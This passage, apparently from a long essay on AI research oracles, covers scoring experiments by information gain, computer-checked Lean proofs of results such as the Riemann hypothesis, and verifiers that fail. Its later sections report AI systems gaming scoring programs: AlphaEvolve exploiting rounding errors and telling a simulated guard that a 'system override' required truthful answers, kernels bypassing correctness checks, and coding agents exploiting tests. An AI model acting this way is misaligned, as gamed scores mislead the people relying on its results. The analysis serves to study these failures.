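The first term of the score is the total uncertainty about the result. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the true theory were known. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which theory is true. It also equals the information gain, the amount by which the experiment should reduce uncertainty about the theories.

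Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one gives a result a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. Overall the result has a probability of 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. Under either theory the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, which gives

1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

If the result is a fair coin flip under both theories, both terms are 1 bit and the experiment scores zero. Scoring by prediction error would give the same coin flip a full bit, which is why a learner rewarded for surprise keeps watching the noisy TV and one rewarded for information gain does not.

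For the chemist's compound, theory A had a probability of 1/3, and theory B, that the compound works only if a second protein is present, had 2/3. Treating another group of ordinary mice would score 0.26 bits, because A predicts success with a probability of 0.9 and B with 0.3. If she instead used mice bred without the second protein, A would still predict 0.9 but B perhaps 0.05, and the score would rise to 0.57 bits. No experiment could score more than 0.92 bits, the total uncertainty between the two theories. She would probably have thought of those mice herself, but she might not have if there were 300 theories and 10,000 possible experiments to consider.

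### Whether this needs an agent

Every number in that calculation is the probability of a particular result if a given theory is true and someone runs a given experiment. A predictor can estimate these probabilities, and a few lines of ordinary code can complete the calculation. No part of the system needs to be trained to prefer low uncertainty. So Bengio and colleagues seem to be right about the case where somebody has already written down a list of experiments.

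In practice, nobody can list all the experiments worth considering, so a model has to propose them. If developers train this experiment generator to get high scores, it will learn to exploit errors in the scoring, much as the search through 1,000 compounds found the overrated ones. But the scores would come from simulated results, so the generator would be less likely to learn to influence a real laboratory.

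Scoring one experiment at a time also misses some good plans. Suppose the disease depends on whether two genes match, and each gene comes in two equally common forms. Reading either gene alone gives no information about whether they match, so each test scores zero, but the two tests together show whether they do. A system can look several steps ahead to find such pairs, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that the computation needed to do this optimally grows exponentially with the number of steps. Looking ahead also begins to resemble the long-term planning that the design is meant to avoid. The chemist can do some of that planning herself by asking about pairs of tests.

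As with the chess predictor, the formula's effect depends on the code around it. Schmidhuber describes work from 1995 that rewarded an agent with almost the same quantity.

### What the score leaves out

The score counts a bit of information about why treated mice prefer one kind of food as much as a bit about whether the compound will save patients. The experiment on mice without the second protein scored higher, but if the chemist only wants to know whether her compound works in ordinary lungs, the lower-scoring experiment may be the better choice. She still has to specify which differences between theories matter to her, though this is a much smaller problem than specifying "find something important".

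The score can also mislead badly when the true theory is missing. Go back to the two equally likely theories that predict success with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and suppose both are wrong and the real chance is about half. The chemist treats 100 mice, and 55 improve. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 9, and each failure divides them by 9. The odds end up at

9⁵⁵ ÷ 9⁴⁵ = 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1

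The system now assigns nearly all its probability to a theory that predicted 90 improvements. It also calculates that further experiments on the matter would provide almost no information, so it will recommend moving on. The chemist would notice that the actual count, 55, is far from 90. One precaution is to include a vague theory that "something else is going on", which gives every result an even chance. Even with a starting probability of one in a million, this theory would easily overtake the other two here. Its rise would indicate that something was missing, but not what. The full posterior is supposed to cover every theory anyone could write down, but the score uses only a sample of them, which may not include the true one.

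Some experiments would be very informative, but nobody should do them. Suppose the chemist gives even odds that her compound destroys the human liver. Giving a patient a high dose might produce a positive result with probability 0.9 if the compound is toxic and 0.1 if it isn't, which gives 0.53 bits of information. For a test on liver cells in a dish, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.4, which gives only 0.03 bits, and she would need about thirty such tests to learn as much. The formula doesn't account for harm to the patient, so it favours the dose. Bengio and colleagues would rely on the guardrail to withhold such a proposal. An ethics committee would also stop this one, so the guardrail is more useful for dangers the committee might not recognise, such as an unfamiliar reaction that gives off a toxic gas.

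A problem similar to Yudkowsky's encryption device arises here too. Suppose someone tosses twenty coins and seals the results in an envelope. If the system treats every unknown fact as part of a theory, opening the envelope earns 20 bits, about 35 times as much as the best mouse experiment. Interfering with a measurement can also earn points. An experiment that randomly changes the microscope's settings creates new uncertainty, and the next experiment can earn points by finding out what the settings are.

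The solution is to exclude this from the question. Bengio and colleagues propose asking for predictions about a world that the AI does not affect. Similarly, the chemist can define her theories as claims about lungs, not about the equipment, and count only information about those claims. This solves the envelope case. The microscope case is harder, because most experiments test a theory and the equipment together. A pale slide may mean less scar tissue or a bad batch of dye, and finding out which is a legitimate part of her work.

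### Running the loop without people

If someone connects the ranking to an automated laboratory that runs the top experiment and adds the result directly to the data, the combined system is an agent whose goal is to reduce uncertainty. Nobody is there to turn down the high dose or ask why 55 mice improved when the theory predicted 90. If developers start keeping whichever version reports the largest fall in uncertainty, a false but decisive entry in the laboratory's records would raise the score as much as a real result would. H59 did much the same thing with its list of discoverers.

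The guardrail then has to catch every dangerous experiment by itself. This is difficult because information gain is highest where plausible theories predict different results, and theories that differ on an experiment's result may well differ on its dangers. A strict guardrail, which blocks any experiment that would be harmful under even one plausible theory, would therefore block many of the most informative experiments, while a lenient one would let the system experiment where its estimates of harm are least certain. A laboratory could avoid part of this problem by letting the loop run only on kinds of experiment that people have approved in advance, such as tests of known compounds on cells in a dish, and having someone sign off on everything else.

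## Checking mathematical proofs

If a mathematician or an AI writes out a proof in enough detail, a program can check all of it before anyone relies on the result. Nobody can check the outcome of an unfamiliar experiment before running it, so somebody has to approve the experiment first.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory people could do this by hand, but there are far too many steps. Even with a computer's help, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and fills about 500,000 lines.

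### How a proof checker works

Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. In Lean, every expression has a type, and a statement is the type of its own proofs. For example, a proof of "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even" is a function that turns any proof that n is divisible by 4 into a proof that n is even. If someone gives this function a proof that n is divisible by 3, the types don't match and Lean rejects the step. A long proof applies functions in this way a huge number of times, and also uses some other rules for building expressions.

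In Lean, a fairly small program called the kernel does this matching. A person or an AI writes short commands, and a larger program expands them into the full expression. The larger program may have bugs, and the AI may be careless or dishonest, but the kernel checks the finished expression from scratch.

The validity of the proof therefore doesn't depend on who wrote it, how, or why. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing formal proofs one of the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again. Because the checker is a program that compares types, an oracle can't persuade it to overlook a gap in an argument, as it might persuade a human reader.

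The statement is another matter. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives this example:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and the part up to the comma introduces four natural numbers. The arrow means "implies". The whole statement means that for any natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. This differs from Fermat's Last Theorem because the natural numbers ℕ include 0 in Lean. Setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement. Lean won't accept a proof of the statement but would accept a disproof, which a careless reader might think refuted Fermat's Last Theorem. Adding the conditions a > 0 and b > 0 repairs the statement.

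### Answers without proofs

Computer algebra systems don't supply proofs, so they can return a formula for the integral of xⁿ that fails when n is −1. In a theorem prover, the user has to state that exception, because without it the formula is false and can't be proved.

Theorem provers used to be so laborious to use that researchers tried combining them with algebra systems. Sarma and Hay describe how the theorem prover Isabelle and the algebra system Maple together proved that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards. The proof works by induction, which means proving the first case and then showing that each case implies the next. Neither program could prove the result alone, because Maple couldn't do induction and Isabelle was poor at expanding (x + 1)⁵, which the second part requires.

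The finished proof is only as reliable as Maple's algebra. Sarma and Hay suggested marking every step that came from the algebra system and giving it a rough grade of certainty. They would trust a proof less if the algebra system was used early, since later steps would build on any mistakes it made. Another approach was to build the algebra system inside the prover, which then proves each simplification. The proof would no longer rely on unchecked algebra, but Sarma and Hay noted that existing algebra systems represented hundreds of years of human work. That objection is probably weaker now that AI can write formal proofs in days.

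### The proofs of 2026

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, while Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages.

Fermat's theorem already had an accepted proof, but AI systems have since formally proved statements that nobody had proved before. According to The Brief (2026), an agent that proposes arguments and checks them in Lean solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for hundreds of dollars each. It also proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results that a model had found and then formalized.

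OpenAI released 722 more papers on 6 October. Its models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson reported that this proof came with a Lean version.

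On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof followed the next day, and the company published both on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

The best-documented check is of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made with Claude and released on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Lean's developers and users certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), using four tests that Buzzard had set out the week before.

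They first confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and has five parts:

| In Lean | In words |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `(_ : s ≠ 1)` | and s is not 1, |
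| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

The third line excludes the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians have long known about. It uses n + 1 instead of n because ℕ starts at 0. The fourth line excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value. Mathlib gives it a conventional value there because a function in Lean must return something for every input. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit the proof.

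Next, dozens of people compiled the code. They also had to make sure that it proved Mathlib's statement and not a similar one. Someone wrote a separate file containing only that statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the statement matched Alpöge's theorem. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also compares the 8,322 Mathlib files the proof uses with the official ones, byte for byte, which rules out a doctored definition of the zeta function.

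Finally, several checkers written in different programming languages went through an exported copy of the proof. The copy contains only the proof itself, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Older versions of con-leche and a sister program neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they didn't support one construction in it, but the newer version of con-leche accepted it.

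According to a Quanta report cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), an expert worked repeatedly with Claude for months to find the proof. Just reading the code, at one line per second for eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written by another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, in ordinary mathematical prose. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

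### Whether the statement is the right one

A person still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a mistake here produces no warning, because the result is still a true theorem, but about something else.

Some flawed formalizations are easy to spot. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a full formalization of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Five minutes later, a user pointed to a line labelled as a placeholder for the zeta function. *Takeuchi Model* (2026) presents a Lean-checked proof about two numbers that add up to 1 and claims that it corresponds to the Riemann hypothesis. Lean checked only the fact about the two numbers, because the formal statement doesn't include the supposed correspondence.

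Large releases are harder to judge. Of the 722 papers from October, 290 came with Lean code, and Xena reports that in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

That is 13 percent of the papers with code, but it doesn't measure how often AI mistranslates theorems into formal language. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects the company simply published what it had finished. To measure mistranslation, people would have to compare the other 252 formal statements with the papers. As of mid-November, nobody had done this systematically, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

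Even if mistranslations are rare, they could make up a large share of the apparent successes. Suppose researchers formalize 1,000 open problems and accidentally make 20 of them easy. An AI proves all 20 and 5 percent of the other 980, which is 49. Only 2 percent of the statements were faulty, but they account for 20 of the 69 proofs Lean accepts, or 29 percent. The chemist's search through 1,000 compounds favoured overrated ones for the same reason. Anyone who runs an AI on a long list of Erdős problems should therefore check the formal statements of the solved ones especially carefully.

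Even reading the statement can take a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state because experts had already defined the zeta function in Mathlib. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

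He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes some sense, because if a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and have no proof. But a definition so loose that it covers extra groups would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

### Axioms and faulty checkers

Every proof starts from axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another allows a proof to pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third is a technical rule for treating equivalent things as equal. But users can add their own axioms, so someone could add the Riemann hypothesis and then "prove" it in one line. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets unfinished proofs compile with a warning.

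This is easy to check, because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Sutherland ran it on the Riemann proof and found only the three standard ones. OpenAI's ten results from August also declare only those three, according to noze, and their main files contain no placeholders.

Faults in the checker are harder to find. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid "disproof", made with AI assistance, that passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug let the proof through. De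 Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the kernel bug.

Mathematicians use several checkers because the same mistake is unlikely to occur in all of them. If each of two checkers accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. But that figure assumes false proofs turn up at random. A prover that searches for a false proof both checkers will accept can try millions of candidates, so the prover's motives matter, at least until someone fixes the bugs. Checkers can also share a flaw. For example, lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

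So far this seems to be mainly a worry about the future. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. But AI has made such bugs easier to find, and there was a short spike of them in Lean and other proof assistants in 2026.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) blames Lean's design. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated definitions, which people using his own system, Isabelle, derive from a few simple principles outside the kernel. He also thinks that storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck wastes memory, and suggests that the second checker may fail too. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

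His point about the size of the kernel seems right, since a smaller program has fewer places where a bug could go unnoticed. The case against second checkers has weakened since he wrote. Developers used an AI system to search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught every mistake the system found. The exported copy of the Riemann proof also let people check the proof with different programs within a day, without having to trust Alpöge's files.

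The most thorough remedy is to prove the checker correct. Breitner's con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement, provided set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions. This covers flaws in Lean's logic as well as programming mistakes. We still have to trust the program that checked con-leche's own proof, but this is probably as much assurance as anyone could reasonably ask for.

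### Proofs that nobody understands

Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't really understand why.

How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the proof. For more than a century, mathematicians have proved results that assume the Riemann hypothesis or one of its generalizations. Alpöge's code also proves the version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. That version implies that a fast test for prime numbers, which Gary Miller published in 1976, is always right, and programmers can rely on the test without understanding the proof.

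Mathematicians who want to use the ideas elsewhere get much less from it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the quantum computing researcher Yuen examined an AI proof in his field and found that the paper spent pages on routine set-up, then introduced the crucial idea as though it were obvious. He wrote that the accompanying Lean proof gave him no understanding. A commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, found most of the October papers hard to read even for experts. A colleague had asked Claude to rewrite the Unique Games paper and got a better version, and the commentator wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. OpenAI described its later manuscripts as a form of raw research data and asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them.

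People also disagree about what a successful check gives someone who hasn't studied the proof. In Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He won't say he knows a theorem is true until he has convinced himself. By that standard, most mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they use, since they rely on colleagues to have read the proofs. Lean is a better authority than a tired referee, but Friedman is right that trusting it is different from following an argument.

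A proof checker also doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving. It would accept a valid proof of a trivial fact about two numbers just as it would accept one of the Riemann hypothesis. An oracle asked for "an important theorem" could therefore return a valid proof every time without ever producing a theorem that a mathematician wanted. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalization but warn that rushing to formalize everything could do lasting damage.

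### Proofs about software

Formal proofs can also cover computer programs, where the formal statement usually differs more from what people want. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

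The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether any crash it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the researchers turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements. A fuzz test may try billions of inputs. Claude proved that no input up to 64 megabytes makes the tested program fail, and the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. The proofs total about 180 million lines for Rocq, another proof assistant. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needs about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction.

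The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them in a widely used library for reading XML files. A program with such a bug cannot be proved safe, so trying to prove it safe exposes the problem.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or the failure of a built-in check. Each program uses only part of a library. The proofs don't show that the output is correct, so a decompression library that returned an empty file every time could pass.

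The test programs also run on a single thread, so the proofs don't cover errors that occur when two parts of a program change the same data at once. The proofs apply to code compiled for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of processor, and compilers produce different instructions for those.

A stronger kind of proof shows that a program matches a full description of what it should do. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard. Such a proof rules out the empty file, but the standard is written in English, so someone has to check that the formal version matches it.

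Suppose the chemist wants proof that the pump in her laboratory will never inject more than 5 millilitres into a dish. An AI could prove that the pump's software never sends a command for more than 5. If the software uses millilitres but the motor is set to centilitres, the proof is still valid, but the pump can inject 50 millilitres. She could add the motor to the formal model, but she would still have to measure a few injections to find out whether the model was right.

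## Checking constructions and programs by running them

Some answers don't need a proof, because a program can test them. If an oracle returns an arrangement of spheres, a program can check whether any of them overlap. If it returns a faster algorithm, someone can time it. These checks usually take much less work than a formal proof, but they rely on a scoring program, and people often make mistakes when they write one.

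### Quick to check, slow to find

Take the set {0, 1, 4, 6}. Every whole number from 1 to 6 is the difference between two of its members:

1 − 0 = 1, 6 − 4 = 2, 4 − 1 = 3, 4 − 0 = 4, 6 − 1 = 5, 6 − 0 = 6

Mathematicians call this a difference basis, and they want one with as few members as possible for the range it covers. Its score is the square of the number of members divided by the top of the range, so lower is better. The score here is 4² ÷ 6 = 2.67. A long-standing record holder had 128 members and covered every number up to 6,166, for a score of 2.657. A computer can check that set almost instantly with 8,128 subtractions, but finding it by trying every set of that size would mean checking more than 10²⁶⁰ sets.

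Many problems with this property belong to a class that computer scientists call NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

The subtractions show that the set covers the range, but they don't rule out a smaller set that also does. A scoring program can therefore confirm that an oracle has beaten a record, but a claim that nobody can ever beat the new record needs a proof.

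### One object or every input

The check on the difference basis is exact, because it uses whole numbers and covers everything anyone claims about the set. Testing a program is different if people want to use it on new inputs. Suppose the chemist asks for a program that measures scar tissue on microscope slides, and tests it on 100 slides she has already measured by hand. If the program fails on 1 percent of all slides, its chance of passing every test is

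0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

A program that fails on 3 percent of slides has about a 5 percent chance of getting all 100 test slides right. A researcher who sees a perfect result can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3 percent. This assumes that the 100 slides are a random sample of the ones she will use, and that nobody picked the program because it did well on those 100.

### AlphaEvolve

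Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for answers that a program can score. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring program. The system then repeats three steps:

1. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions.
2. The scoring program runs each version and gives it a number.
3. The versions with the best scores become the starting material for the next round.

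The programs usually search for the answer rather than write it down directly. Each one gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of objects.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. For example, it found 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had guessed that such a set existed but had failed to find one in many months. AlphaEvolve also lowered the difference-basis record from 2.657 to 2.639, though only after the mathematicians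 gave it code for a known family of sets.

Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that an expert might have matched any one of the results in a few months. His team took a day or two for each, often working outside its own fields. Preparing a problem took the team up to a few hours on average, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes other experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

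Sometimes the mathematicians wanted a program that would work for every size of a problem, such as a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For this puzzle, they scored programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36 or 2,025. AlphaEvolve found a program that tiled those grids optimally but was unreliable on other sizes.

A proof can close this gap. In another problem, AlphaEvolve found a construction that did well on many prime numbers. A second AI system derived a formula for its size, and a third turned the argument into a Lean proof covering infinitely many primes. The proof for the four-dimensional version was too hard for the third system, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

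### A score better than the best possible

Georgiev and colleagues also tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover a known result about graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some pairs of them. A graph's edge density is the share of pairs that are joined, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are joined. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density.

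A graph with an edge density of up to one half need not contain any triangles, because you can split the points into two equal groups and draw edges only between the groups. Above one half, some triangles are unavoidable, and the mathematician Alexander Razborov has proved exactly how many.

AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The scoring program plotted each graph as a point using its two densities, connected neighbouring points with straight lines, and gave a better score for a smaller area under the lines.

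The straight lines were a mistake because Razborov's curve bulges upwards between certain graphs, such as the one with two equal groups and the similar one with three. A straight line between two such graphs runs below the curve, through combinations of densities that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve learned to place its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. Every graph it supplied was real, but its score ended up better than the curve itself would score.

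The repair uses two facts. Removing edges never creates a triangle, and adding edges raises the triangle density at most three times as fast as the edge density. From each point, the new scoring program draws a horizontal line to the left and a line with slope 3 to the right, and measures the area that lies under all of these lines.

We can see the difference by working out both scores for just the two-group and three-group graphs, which have edge densities of 1/2 and 2/3:

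| | Triangle density at edge density 0.6 | Area between the two graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.133 | 0.0185 |
| True minimum | 0.142 | 0.0194 |
| Repaired score | 0.222 | 0.0288 |

The straight line gives a smaller area than the true curve, so leaving a gap between the graphs improves the score. Under the repaired score, a gap always makes the score worse, and AlphaEvolve can reduce the area only by supplying real graphs in between. With this change, its answers converged to Razborov's curve.

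The mathematicians noticed the mistake because they already knew the best possible score. On an open problem, the best possible score is unknown, so they could have mistaken the false score for a new record.

A surprising score can also mean that the researchers were wrong. In a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted the answer Georgiev and colleagues had believed complete. Looking at its examples, they realised they had overlooked the effect of one of their conditions. This led them to propose two new inequalities, both of which another mathematician later proved.

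### Rounding errors and gullible helpers

Many of the other loopholes came from approximate arithmetic. In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a very irregular one, for which the scoring program estimated areas incorrectly and gave an impossibly high score. The mathematicians say they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width.

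In a problem about infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another, a solution could have used nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors, so the scoring program only accepted contacts inside a cube of side 100. For another problem, the team wrote a fast scoring program that rounded its numbers and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions.

Rounding doesn't always invalidate a result. AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more sphere than the previous record. The computed overlap was tiny, and mathematicians could prove that an exact arrangement existed close by.

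Language models are less reliable verifiers than arithmetic. In one game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that was told not to reveal the function. Eventually, the programs asked questions that led the model to mention the formula. The team then limited the model to answering "yes" or "no", much as Armstrong and O'Rourke limit their low-bandwidth oracle. This stopped the leak, but the model often gave wrong answers.

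In a logic puzzle, cheap models played three guards, and a program had to find a $110 prize by questioning them. AlphaEvolve soon found a perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood the convoluted questions. AlphaEvolve eventually cheated by telling a guard that a system override required truthful answers, and this earned the full $110.

### Speed-ups that were not real

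In February 2025, Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The company reported that some ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the usual versions. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports that outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. Sakana then admitted that some kernels had used a memory flaw in the scoring program to bypass the check for correct results. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user spotted the problem by examining some of the kernels.

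Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists similar tricks, including kernels that do nothing. These can pass if the scoring program reads the result from memory that still holds the right answer from an earlier calculation. They also take almost no time, so each looks faster than any kernel that does the calculation. The lab therefore gives guidelines for judging whether a claimed speed-up is plausible.

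Running an answer also lets its code affect the machine before anyone has read it. A proof checker only examines a proof, but a scoring program has to execute a kernel to score it, and Sakana's kernels could interfere with the program scoring them. An oracle's users would need to run its code on an isolated machine and store the correct answers where the code can't reach them.

### Tests that reject correct programs

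A verifier can also fail in the other direction. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used to compare their models. Each problem describes a fault in real software, and hidden tests check whether the model's change fixes it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, and so rejected many correct solutions. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

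One problem asked for a change to a diagram tool so that it would show type annotations from the code. The hidden tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A model that made the change correctly but gave the function a different name would fail.

The auditors chose problems that a model had struggled with, so 59.4 percent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But they found about 82 faulty problems, which means that at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems were faulty.

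These faults can make a pass misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a detail that GPT-5.2's reasoning showed it remembered from the software's release notes. Every model OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions from memory.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If the estimate is right, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least about a tenth of the benchmark.

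### Loopholes without a goal

Even if an oracle has no goals, a scaffold that searches its outputs for the highest score can return one that exploits a loophole. Suppose an oracle writes plausible kernels, and one in 10,000 happens to fool the scoring program. Someone who asks for a single kernel will almost never get a fake. But a scaffold that requests 100,000 kernels and keeps the fastest can expect about ten fakes, and will almost certainly return one of them. The chemist's overrated compounds were selected in the same way. In a loop like AlphaEvolve's, the fake would also be used as an example for the next round.

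The AlphaEvolve cases don't show how much of the cheating came from selection alone, because a language model can also look for loopholes on purpose. In the logic puzzle, the model proposed in its notes to attack the simulation instead of playing by the rules. A predictor trained without goals would probably produce fewer deliberate exploits, but the scaffold would still select accidental ones.

Evidence on how often this happens is patchy. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code explicitly exploited their tests. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (ICLR 2026) analyses thousands of runs in which three leading models tried to speed up kernels and other algorithms. The researchers showed the agents only an easily computed score, but also measured performance on held-out tasks. A gain in the score that doesn't carry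 over to the held-out tasks is a sign of exploitation.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4 percent of tasks was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A review by AI agents with human supervision put this at 4.1 percent. These figures count tasks with weak tests, which a model may still solve honestly. How often models exploit weak tests also depends on how long the search runs, so a rate measured on single attempts could be far too low for a search through 100,000 attempts.

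Users can protect themselves by keeping a second, stricter scoring program out of the search and running it only on the winner. If the winner fails, they shouldn't just repeat the search until something passes, because that would make the second program part of the search.

### An attack that others could run

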